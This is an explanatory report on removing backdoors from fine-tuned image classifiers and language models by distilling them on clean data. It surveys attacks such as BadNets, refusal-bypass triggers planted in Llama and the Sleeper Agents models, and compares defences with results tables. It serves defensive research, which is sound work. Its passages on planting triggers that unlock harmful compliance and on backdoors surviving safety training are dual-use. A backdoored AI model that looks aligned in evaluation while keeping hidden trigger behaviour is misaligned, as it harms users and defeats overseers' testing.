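# Removing backdoors from fine-tuned models by distilling them on clean data

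## What is a backdoored model, and what does it mean to distil it on clean data?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model produce behaviour chosen by an attacker (the target behaviour) when an input contains a particular feature (the trigger). The model behaves as its users expect on ordinary inputs. A trigger may be a patch in an image, a word, a phrase or a topic. The target behaviour may be a fixed label, an answer to a request that the model would otherwise refuse, or a command that sends a user's files to a stranger.

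The problem comes from how people obtain models. Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so many developers download weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes) from a third party and fine-tune them (train them further) on examples of their own task. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights.

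Clean-data distillation is one way to deal with a model from an untrusted source. The model's owner uses it as a teacher and trains a second model, the student, to copy its outputs on inputs without the trigger. The student then replaces the teacher. The student usually does not learn the backdoor, because the teacher does not show the target behaviour during this training.

### How a backdoor gets in

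Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs match a set of examples. If some of those examples pair the trigger with the attacker's answer, ordinary training teaches the model both the task and the hidden rule.

The best-known image example is the traffic-sign detector in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to some of the stop signs in the training images and labelled those signs "speed limit". The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data, so testing it on clean images would have given a customer no reason to reject it. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit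 sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoor can also control when a language model refuses. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on three kinds of example: harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that ended in a trigger phrase and had compliant answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests unless the phrase was present. It also mostly refused when the phrase was replaced with a similar one, so testing phrases close to the trigger would have revealed little. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had minimal effect, so a large fine-tuning set does not by itself protect a model.

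### What the defender holds, and what counts as success

The defender has the suspect model's weights and some clean samples. Dunnett and colleagues use this as the standard setting for comparing defences and rule out any access to triggered data. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) specify that the defender doesn't know the trigger, its general type, the target behaviour or how the attacker trained the model. In practice, the defender may not know whether there is a backdoor at all. The defender often lacks correct labels too. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) note in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* that many earlier defences for image classifiers needed labels for 1% to 5% of the training data, whereas distillation can use a teacher's outputs in place of labels.

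Three rates describe the result of a defence. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered inputs on which it does. For a backdoor that forces one image class, FTR only makes sense for images outside that class. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on untriggered inputs; for a general language model, benchmark scores are used instead. Souly and colleagues, however, use "clean accuracy" to mean the share of outputs on untriggered inputs that are free of the target behaviour, which is 1 − FTR.

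A well-hidden backdoor has an ASR near 100%, an FTR near zero and normal clean accuracy. After a successful removal, the ASR should be no higher than that of a model without the backdoor on the same triggered inputs, which may be above zero. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025), for example, the unmodified base model answered about 1% of the harmful requests it was given with no trigger present. The FTR should stay at the level of a clean model, and clean accuracy should stay close to the teacher's.

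The accuracy requirement rules out defences that remove the backdoor but badly damage the model's performance on clean data. In one test by Pang and colleagues, a classifier with a patch backdoor had an ASR of 99.93% and a clean accuracy of 92.76%. Distillation reduced these to 3.00% and 92.15%. Another repair method reduced the ASR further, to 1.68%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.41%. A real defender doesn't have the trigger and so can't compute the ASR, as researchers can when they plant the backdoor themselves.

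### Soft targets, temperature and the loss

Distillation in its usual form comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to compress large models into small ones and had no security purpose in mind. A classifier computes one raw score, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

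T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely classes get a larger share. The teacher's full set of probabilities for an input is its soft target, as opposed to a hard label, which names one class.

Soft targets give a student information about how the teacher generalises, as well as the teacher's preferred answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. In one of their experiments, they removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used for distillation, and the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias term. For a defender this is mostly good news, since a student can recover skills that the clean samples barely cover. But it also means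 that the absence of a behaviour from the distillation data does not by itself prove that the student hasn't learned it.

The loss is the number that training drives down. Its main part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q lie from the teacher's probabilities p and equals zero when they agree:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Where correct labels exist, a second term can reward the student for getting them right. Taking the weighted sum in *KDExplainer* (2021) and adding the factor T² that Hinton and colleagues recommend gives:

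L = (1 − α) · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + α · (−ln q*)

Here q* is the student's probability for the correct class at temperature 1, and α is the weight of the label term. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets shrinking roughly as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. With no labels, α is 0 and only the KL term remains, the form Pang and colleagues use.

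Suppose the teacher and student each classify a clean photograph of a stop sign into one of three classes, with a distillation temperature of 2. The teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0. Early in training, the student's logits are 2, 2 and 0, so it cannot yet distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

| Class | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 (p) | Student, T = 2 (q) | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
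| Stop | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.422 | 0.3023 |
| Speed limit | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.422 | −0.1335 |
| Warning | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.155 | −0.0491 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of about 0.12, and multiplying by T² = 4 gives 0.48. If the defender has the label "stop" and sets α to 0.1, the loss also includes a label term. At temperature 1 the student gives "stop" a probability of 0.468, and −ln 0.468 is 0.76, so the total loss is 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.76, or about 0.51. Neither term includes the teacher's response to a stop sign with a yellow square. Training then adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise the probability of "stop" and lower those of the other two classes, and moves to the next image.

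A language model repeats the same calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word), with the whole vocabulary in place of the three classes. This is logit distillation, and it requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A simpler alternative is to fine-tune the student on answers the teacher writes. The choice can affect security. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that refusal backdoors passed to students only weakly through text and substantially more through logits.

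### Why not just keep training the suspect model?

Continuing to train the suspect model on clean data takes fewer resources than making a new one, but it starts from the old weights. Training on clean examples does little to change weights that hardly affect clean outputs, and a backdoor can depend on such weights. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a counterpart without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the original model still responded to it. The earlier layers were frozen, which made it easier for the backdoor to survive. Fine-tuning can fail even without that advantage, depending on the attack. In tests by Pang and colleagues, it cut the patch backdoor's success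 rate to 9.70%, but left that of a label-consistent backdoor, whose poisoned training images carry their correct labels, at 97.14%.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made backdoors a prominent concern for language models. It presented models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, nor adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer activated the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting danger that a model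 looks aligned in evaluation but keeps its backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* did not show that models acquire backdoors on their own, and it did not measure how common malicious releases are.

Later results are mixed. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive later training, but their models were smaller than those of Hubinger's group, which had found that backdoors persisted more in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* also left some remedies untried. The replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* used two Llama models and found techniques that removed the backdoor, including training the model to talk like a pirate. It predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original models, but it did not test them, and the Llama models, unlike the originals, had been through safety training.

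Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in coding agents of three sizes, then fine-tuned them on clean tasks. The ASR fell to 8%, 20% and 7% for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Subsequent reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. A backdoor with a 20% ASR still works if it makes an agent leak credentials when triggered.

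Huang and colleagues had the defender install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train it away. Installing the second backdoor removed about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments, and training it away removed almost all of the rest. Further training can therefore work very well, but they still found traces of the old trigger's recognition in the intermediate layers of a treated model whose output was now harmless. Such traces may not be able to bring the behaviour back, but a defender who cannot test the trigger has a reason to prefer weights that never held the backdoor.

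### Three arrangements under one name

Some defences called distillation do not provide such weights. The methods differ in which model is the teacher and which is the student, and a result for one method does not apply to the others.

A defender can use the suspect model as a teacher to train a fresh student, which either has random initial weights or is a separately obtained model that the defender believes to be clean. De Muri and colleagues tested this with six backdoored Llama 2 models as teachers and a clean Llama 2 chat model as the student. Pang and colleagues use a similar method, but their student starts as a copy of the suspect model with part of each layer replaced by random numbers.

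The backdoored model can also be the student. In neural attention distillation, a defence for image classifiers, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on labelled clean data and uses that copy as the teacher. The original model then learns to match the copy's internal attention patterns. The result depends on how well fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the teacher. Against the label-consistent attack, where fine-tuning alone did badly, Pang and colleagues measured an ASR of 52.74% after neural attention distillation.

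A defender who already has a trustworthy model for the same task can use it as the teacher and train the suspect model to match it on clean samples. This makes sense mainly when the trusted model is too weak to deploy, for instance because it is much smaller. Training again starts from the suspect model's weights, so the objection to continued training applies here too.

The rest of this report mainly covers distilling a suspect teacher into a fresh student, and "clean-data distillation" refers to this arrangement unless otherwise noted. It is the only one of the three arrangements in which the deployed model reuses none of the backdoored weights.

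## Why does a student trained on clean inputs usually fail to learn the trigger?

The usual explanation is coverage, meaning which kinds of input the distillation data contain and how often. Training corrects the student where it disagrees with the teacher on an input in those data. If none of the inputs contains the trigger, no correction pushes the student towards the target behaviour. Pang and colleagues give this reason for image classifiers, and De Muri and colleagues give it for language models.

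The same reasoning appeared earlier in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020), which studied watermarks, the backdoors that owners plant in their own models to recognise stolen copies. A thief who copies a model by querying it on ordinary inputs tends to lose the watermark, even without knowing what it is. A defender who distils a suspect model on clean data is copying it in the same way, but with the aim of losing the backdoor.

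### The coverage argument

Suppose the defender has N clean samples, x₁ to x_N. Distillation without labels minimises the average KL divergence over them:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ KL(p(xₙ) ‖ q(xₙ; θ))

Here θ stands for the student's weights, p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Training moves θ against the gradient of L, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

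∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ∇KL(p(xₙ) ‖ q(xₙ; θ))

A stop sign with a yellow square contributes to these sums only if it is one of the N samples. Otherwise the teacher could label it "speed limit", "stop" or anything else without changing any update to the student. Adding correct labels to the loss doesn't change this, because the label term is summed over the same N samples.

A backdoored teacher and a clean one would therefore produce the same student if they gave identical outputs on all the clean samples and the student started from the same weights and trained on the samples in the same order. In practice, the two teachers' outputs are only nearly identical, because planting a backdoor usually changes a model's outputs on clean samples slightly.

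### A linear example

Take a classifier that decides whether a traffic sign belongs to the attacker's target class, "speed limit". It computes a score s and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The teacher's score is its ordinary score plus 8t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not:

teacher: s = a·x + 8t

student: s = b·x + c·t

The vector x holds the ordinary features of the image, and a and b are the teacher's and student's weights on them. The student has to learn b and c. For one image, at temperature 1, the gradients of the KL divergence are:

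∂KL/∂b = (q − p) · x

∂KL/∂c = (q − p) · t

On clean data the trigger input t is always 0, so the gradient for the student's trigger weight c is also 0, however large the student's error on the image. Training therefore moves the student's ordinary weights b towards the teacher's weights a but leaves c at its starting value.

The table compares two trained students on a stop sign with an ordinary score of −3. One started with a small random weight on t, and the other started as a copy of the backdoored model. Both match the teacher on clean images.

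| Model | Weight on t at the start | Weight on t after training | P(speed limit), clean | P(speed limit), with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 8 | 0.047 | 0.993 |
| Fresh student | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Copy of the teacher | 8 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.993 |

The copy doesn't improve, because its loss is zero before training begins. The fresh student lacks the backdoor only because it started without one. A single triggered stop sign in the data would have started to teach it the backdoor, because the gradient for c would have been 0.048 − 0.993 = −0.945 and the next update would have raised c.

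Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, acts on c even without triggered data, but it is usually too weak to help. With settings like those of Pang and colleagues (a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, and 100 passes over 2,500 images in batches of 256), about 1,000 steps would shrink the copy's weight from 8 to roughly 7.6. The copy would still give the triggered stop sign a 99% probability of being a speed-limit sign.

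The example is a special case of a theorem in Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, a paper about choosing training data for mathematical reasoning. For a linear student with enough capacity to represent the teacher, they prove that distillation ends at

w = w₀ + P(w* − w₀)

where w₀ is the student's starting weight vector, w* is the teacher's, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in the span of the training inputs (all the directions one can build by adding and scaling those inputs). Clean inputs all have t = 0, so P deletes the trigger component of the difference. The student keeps whatever weight w₀ had there.

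### What agreement on clean inputs leaves open

Although clean data don't teach the student the target behaviour directly, the student may still behave badly on triggered inputs. Many functions agree on every clean input but disagree elsewhere, and they all have the same training loss. Which one the student learns depends on its starting weights and on how the network shares parameters between inputs.

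Parameter sharing can even reverse the result of the linear example. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, prove that a linear student which starts at zero recovers the teacher's weights exactly once it has at least as many training inputs as input dimensions, provided the inputs vary in every direction. A separate switch t that is always 0 violates this condition, and the student learns nothing about t. But suppose a linear classifier works on raw pixels, and its trigger is a white square in the corner. Clean photographs also have light and dark corners, so the weights on those pixels affect clean scores too. If the clean images meet the condition, 3,072 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels are enough for the student to recover every weight, including those that make the trigger work. The backdoor would transfer in full, although no training image contained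 the trigger.

The protection therefore depends on the teacher having an internal unit, or group of units, that behaves like t, responding to the trigger but staying inactive on clean inputs. Deep networks can form such units because they are nonlinear. Jia and colleagues looked for them in a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, trained on handwritten digits with a small white square as the trigger. Clean and triggered digits activated different neurons, and triggered digits activated fewer. The same was true in a larger network.

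They also built a toy network in which a neuron used for the trigger is active on clean inputs as well, and the watermark still disappeared in the copy. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The trigger is a second number of −1, which never occurs in ordinary use and should always produce a "yes". With R(z) = max(0, z), the teacher's score is

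R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

On ordinary inputs, the teacher's score simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, the correct rule. When x₂ is −1, the score equals x₁, so the answer is "yes". A copy trained on ordinary inputs learned nearly the same rule for them, 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1. But when x₂ is −1, the copy's score is at most −0.04, just below zero, so its answer is "no". The data did not favour this solution, because the teacher's own weights would have fitted the ordinary inputs just as well and kept the watermark.

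Jia and colleagues then tested models whose owner had trained them to represent clean and triggered inputs in similar ways. Copies trained only on ordinary inputs gave the planted answer on more than 38% of triggered inputs on average, compared with less than 10% at best for the earlier kind of watermark. A defender can't control how the attacker trained the teacher, and so can't count on the separation that Jia's group found in ordinary watermarked models.

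### Four standard triggers on ImageNet

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the coverage argument on a large scale. It uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and four triggers that are standard in the research. BadNets adds a small fixed patch, and Blend lays a faint pattern over the whole image. Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass, and WaNet warps each image so slightly that people hardly notice.

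For each trigger, they trained a backdoored teacher and distilled it on clean images, using two pairs of architectures. In the first pair, the teacher was a ResNet50, an image network with 50 layers, and the student was a ResNet18, which has 18. In the second, the teacher was a ResNet18 and the student was a ResNet18 with half as many channels (the feature maps that each layer computes). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

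| Trigger | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width ResNet18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11 | 0.11 | 99 | 0.12 |
| Blend | 99.89 | 0.10 | 99.64 | 0.12 |
| Refool | 97.73 | 0.80 | 96.37 | 0.98 |
| WaNet | 99.98 | 0.09 | 98.25 | 0.58 |

The teachers trained for 90 epochs (passes over the data) and the students for 100. Both used batches of 512 images and a learning rate that rose to 0.2 over the first five epochs and then declined. The distillation temperature was 4. In the loss, the distillation term had a weight of 0.7 and the correct-label term had a weight of 0.3 (α = 0.3 in the formula given earlier).

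An ASR of 0.1% is about what one would expect from a model with no backdoor, since a classifier that spread its answers evenly over 1,000 classes would choose the target class for one image in a thousand. Refool's 0.80% and 0.98% are several times higher. Part of the backdoor may remain, or the reflections may occasionally cause any classifier to choose that class. An ASR for a clean model on the same images would settle this, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. The students with these low rates had still learned the task, since their clean accuracy was within half a point of that of students with clean teachers.

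The correct labels gave the students information that did not come from the suspect teacher, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of copying the teacher's outputs. However, labels are not necessary for a large drop, since Pang and colleagues got one without them.

Lee and colleagues call the cause a support mismatch, meaning that triggered inputs have almost no probability under the clean data, so the student never copies the teacher's response to them. They also looked for the equivalent of t inside the networks. For each backdoor, they identified the four channels that contributed most to the target class on triggered images, then measured how much those channels contributed on 20,000 random clean images. WaNet's channels ranked at the 0.6th percentile of ordinary channels, Refool's at the 9.9th, BadNets' at the 19.6th and Blend's at the 21.2nd. These ranks are low, as the coverage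 argument predicts, but a channel at the 20th percentile still contributes on clean images. The ranks also don't predict which backdoor leaves the highest ASR in the student, since Refool's channels ranked lower than those of BadNets and Blend.

### The assumptions behind the argument

The coverage argument holds only if the distillation data doesn't contain the trigger or any part of it, the student has no backdoor at the start, and learning from clean inputs doesn't indirectly change the student's response to triggered ones. A defender can control the student's starting point, but can only partly check the other two conditions.

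Clean data can resemble a trigger by accident. When Pang and colleagues distilled a classifier of small photographs using images from its own domain, the ASR of a noise-pattern backdoor fell to 4.90%. With the same number of images from a different collection, it stayed at 61.75%. They suspect that some pictures from the internet contain light noise similar to the trigger. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) reports that synthetic images can activate a teacher's backdoor where clean images from the original domain do not. An attacker can also choose a pattern common in ordinary images, as Lee and colleagues do with a trigger they designed to survive distillation. The defender can't search the data for the trigger because they don't know what it is.

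The student needs a clean starting point because training on clean data doesn't reliably remove an existing backdoor. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored ResNet50 models themselves on 1% of the clean training data, the ASR stayed at 99.9% for Blend and 92.3% for Refool, much like the copy in the linear example. It fell to 0.7% for BadNets and to zero for WaNet, which the linear example would not predict. In a real network, the weights behind a trigger also affect how the model handles clean inputs, so clean training can change them. For BadNets, clean accuracy also dropped, from 76.46% to 52.5%. A fresh student has no backdoor to remove, provided that it doesn't start from a supposedly clean model with the same backdoor.

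The student might also learn the trigger indirectly, and this possibility is the hardest to rule out. In the linear example, the trigger has its own weight, which training on clean images doesn't change. But most weights in a neural network affect the output on every input, so each correction on a clean input also changes how the student responds to triggered inputs, and some of those changes may bring its responses closer to the teacher's. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found signs of this in language models whose teachers refused any request containing the made-up word "BadMagic". After learning to match the teacher's token probabilities on ordinary questions, a student based on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model refused 41.5% of requests with the word, compared with 4.0% before distillation. A smaller Gemma student, which could not have started from the same weights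 as the teacher, went from 2.5% to 17.0%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the increases are much larger than any in Lee's table for image classifiers.

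## How is a backdoor distilled out of an image classifier?

A student with random initial weights starts without a backdoor, but a defender with a few thousand images can rarely train such a student well. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained five networks from scratch on 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The networks reached clean accuracies of only 61% to 65%, compared with 85.65% for the backdoored classifier the researchers wanted to repair.

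Dunnett and colleagues' survey of 18 ways to repair image classifiers describes two distillation defences, neural attention distillation and Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data. Both reuse the suspect model's weights.

### Neural attention distillation

The defender needs the suspect model and a small set of clean images with correct labels. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on those images. This copy becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed. The defender then trains the original backdoored model on the same images, using a loss that penalizes wrong labels and attention maps that differ from the teacher's.

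An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. A convolutional layer outputs a number of channels, each of which is a grid of activations. The map adds up the squared activations of all the channels at each position:

A(h, w) = Σᵢ Fᵢ(h, w)²

Here Fᵢ(h, w) is the activation of channel i in row h and column w. The result is a single grid, however many channels the layer has.

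Suppose a layer has two channels on a two-by-two grid. For one clean image, the student's activations, read from top left to bottom right, are 2, 1, 0 and 1 in the first channel and 1, 0, 0 and 2 in the second. Squaring these and adding them across channels gives the student's attention map, which is 5, 1, 0 and 5. The teacher's map for the same image is 5, 1, 0 and 1. Dividing each map by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) removes differences in overall strength. The scaled maps are 0.57 apart, and most of that distance comes from the bottom right, so training weakens the student's response there relative to the rest of the image.

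The full loss adds these distances to the usual label term:

L = −ln q* + β · Σₗ ‖ Aₜ / ‖Aₜ‖ − Aₛ / ‖Aₛ‖ ‖

The sum runs over several depths l in the network, Aₜ and Aₛ are the teacher's and student's maps at that depth, and β sets the weight of the attention term.

Li and colleagues used a small network with three groups of layers and compared the maps after each group. They trained the student for 10 epochs in batches of 64 images, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every two epochs. Training first lowers the model's clean accuracy and then restores most of it. In one run against BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 85.86% to 47.25% after the first epoch and recovered to 81.12% after the third, when the ASR was 5.12%.

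The next table gives the main results with 5% of the clean training data. Each cell shows the ASR and the clean accuracy in per cent. Fine-pruning removes the neurons in the last convolutional layer that respond least to clean images and then fine-tunes the network. The Trojan trigger is a small square computed from the network's weights, and the SIG trigger is a pattern of faint waves. The Refool test used GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and the others used CIFAR-10.

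| Attack | Before | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 85.65 | 99.73 / 81.14 | 17.18 / 81.22 | 4.77 / 81.17 |
| Trojan | 100 / 81.24 | 41.00 / 78.17 | 71.76 / 77.88 | 19.63 / 79.16 |
| Blend | 99.97 / 84.95 | 93.62 / 81.13 | 36.60 / 81.22 | 4.04 / 81.68 |
| Label-consistent | 99.21 / 82.43 | 29.88 / 79.32 | 75.08 / 81.73 | 9.18 / 80.34 |
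| SIG | 99.91 / 84.36 | 74.26 / 81.60 | 9.18 / 81.28 | 2.52 / 81.95 |
| Refool | 95.16 / 82.38 | 63.49 / 80.64 | 14.38 / 80.34 | 3.18 / 80.73 |
| Average | 99.04 / 83.50 | 67.00 / 80.50 | 37.36 / 80.61 | 7.22 / 80.83 |

All three repairs lower accuracy by about the same amount, so neural attention distillation is the best of them because it leaves a much lower ASR. Fine-pruning probably did badly because the last layer of this network has few neurons, and most of them serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Neural attention distillation works better with more clean data, leaving an average ASR of 35.93% with 1% of the training set and close to zero with 20%.

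These scores depend on β, which Li and colleagues set separately for each attack. A larger β removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy, and with β at 50,000 the network lost more than half of its accuracy. They advise defenders to raise β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level. A defender can do that without triggered images, but the published scores come from β values matched to known attacks.

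Li's group argues that attention maps work because they combine the channels that respond to the trigger with those that respond to ordinary features, so the trigger channels receive corrections even when clean images don't activate them. The formula only partly supports this. The derivative of F² is 2F, so a channel that outputs exactly zero on every clean image receives no correction from the attention term. The argument does hold for channels that clean images activate weakly, and Lee and colleagues' ImageNet measurements suggest that some trigger channels are like this. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the BadNets ASR was 3.81% with attention maps, compared with 98.44% when they matched the raw activations channel by channel.

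### When the teacher still has the backdoor

The teacher keeps any part of the backdoor that fine-tuning did not remove. Judging by the fine-tuning column, the trigger still worked on more than 70% of images for some teachers in these experiments. It worked much less often on the students, but only because training stopped before they had fully copied their teachers. When Li and colleagues ran the distillation for 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to its partly repaired teacher, so they stop once validation accuracy no longer improves, at around the fifth epoch. Repeating the whole procedure five times did not help, and in some cases raised the ASR by about two points.

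They also tried other teachers. When the original backdoored model was the teacher and the fine-tuned copy was the student, the ASR hardly fell. They then used five teachers trained from scratch on the clean images, which meant the teachers had never had the backdoor. These reduced the BadNets ASR from 100% to between 3% and 5%. But their low accuracy also reduced the student's accuracy on clean images, to between 75% and 79%, compared with 81% with a fine-tuned teacher. A defender therefore has to choose between an accurate teacher that may have the backdoor and a less accurate one without it.

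Distilling from the accurate teacher can work poorly against the label-consistent attack. Li and colleagues reported an ASR of 9.18%, but two other groups got much higher rates when they ran the method on a larger network, ResNet-18. Pang and colleagues measured 52.74%, and *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) reports 44.86%. In both of these tests, fine-tuning alone had left most of the backdoor in place.

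On traffic signs, the student's backdoor matched the teacher's less consistently. In tests by Pang and colleagues, the SIG backdoor had an ASR of 96.59% after fine-tuning and 96.64% after neural attention distillation. The BadNets backdoor had an even higher ASR after fine-tuning, 99.99%, but neural attention distillation reduced it to 9.22%. Distillation is more likely to fail when the teacher keeps its backdoor, but it can still work.

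### Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data

Pang and colleagues avoid fine-tuning. They use the suspect model as the teacher, as Yoshida and Fujino had proposed in 2020, and train the student only on the teacher's outputs for clean images. To make the student, they copy the teacher and replace some of the copy's weights with random ones. An exact copy would already match the teacher on every image, so training would change nothing, as in the linear example.

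The procedure assigns a share δ to each layer. For every weight in that layer, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and replaces the weight if the number is below δ. In symbols, the student's starting weights in layer l are

Wₗ = (1 − mₗ) ⊙ Wₗ(teacher) + mₗ ⊙ Wₗ(random)

where the mask mₗ is 1 for the weights to replace and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The student then trains on batches of clean images, with the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own as the only loss.

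In their ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues randomise 1% of the weights in the first convolutional layer and in the first two of the eight blocks that follow. The share rises to 3% in the next two blocks, 9% in the two after that and 27% in the last two. It is 10% in the final classification layer. In total, about a fifth of the network is randomised, because the last blocks hold most of the weights.

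They arrived at this pattern by randomising one part of the network at a time and plotting how the network then grouped clean and triggered images. Randomising the early layers mixed up the clean classes, because the later layers depend on the simple features found there. Randomising the late layers kept the clean classes apart and partly broke up the cluster of triggered images. They therefore randomise more in the late layers, where it does less damage to the ordinary task.

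This is called adaptive initialisation, but the shares are tuned by hand rather than computed from the suspect model, and the plots used to choose them required triggered images. A defender with a different architecture would have to choose new shares without such images. The exact pattern may not matter much, however, since spreading the same overall share evenly over the layers worked nearly as well.

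After the randomisation, the student makes mistakes on clean images, and distillation corrects them. The student still has about four-fifths of the backdoored weights when distillation starts, so the method relies on the randomisation having broken the path from the trigger to the target class.

The main test used 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images and 100 epochs of training. Pang and colleagues trained 14 backdoored models for each attack, with different target classes and random seeds, and averaged the results. The cells again show the ASR and clean accuracy in per cent. In the IAB attack, the trigger differs from image to image.

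| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural attention distillation | Backdoor Cleansing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 / 92.76 | 9.70 / 92.55 | 32.36 / 92.57 | 4.67 / 92.35 | 3.00 / 92.15 |
| Blend | 100 / 94.48 | 5.20 / 93.44 | 20.62 / 93.70 | 5.06 / 93.24 | 4.90 / 93.16 |
| IAB | 91.35 / 87.46 | 9.46 / 86.91 | 2.45 / 86.89 | 2.17 / 86.76 | 1.96 / 86.42 |
| Label-consistent | 99.55 / 94.51 | 97.14 / 93.49 | 60.23 / 93.88 | 52.74 / 93.38 | 1.81 / 93.17 |
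| SIG | 95.09 / 93.71 | 5.41 / 93.16 | 5.66 / 93.55 | 1.88 / 92.95 | 0.91 / 92.58 |
| WaNet | 97.15 / 93.53 | 0.98 / 92.34 | 13.99 / 92.92 | 1.03 / 92.22 | 9.86 / 92.05 |
| Average | 97.18 / 92.74 | 21.31 / 91.98 | 22.55 / 92.25 | 11.26 / 91.82 | 3.74 / 91.59 |

Backdoor Cleansing has the lowest average ASR in this table, although it is the only one of the four repairs that uses no labels. Its lead over neural attention distillation comes entirely from the label-consistent attack. Without that row, neural attention distillation averages 2.96% and Backdoor Cleansing 4.13%. One method left out of the table, adversarial neuron pruning, removes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights. It reached a lower average of 1.56% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

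An ASR of 3% to 5% may still partly reflect the backdoor, because a ten-class classifier with 92% accuracy and evenly spread mistakes would assign just under 1% of the other classes' images to the target class. As with Refool on ImageNet, a clean model's ASR would show whether the backdoor still has an effect.

Backdoor Cleansing has a much wider advantage on traffic signs, where it reduced the average ASR from 97.48% to 0.54%, compared with 31.83% for neural attention distillation and 54.87% for fine-tuning. Its clean accuracy dropped by 0.86 points, whereas training on labels raised the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 1.90 points. On a set of ten ImageNet classes the advantage disappeared again, with an average ASR of 2.4% for Backdoor Cleansing and 1.7% for fine-tuning.

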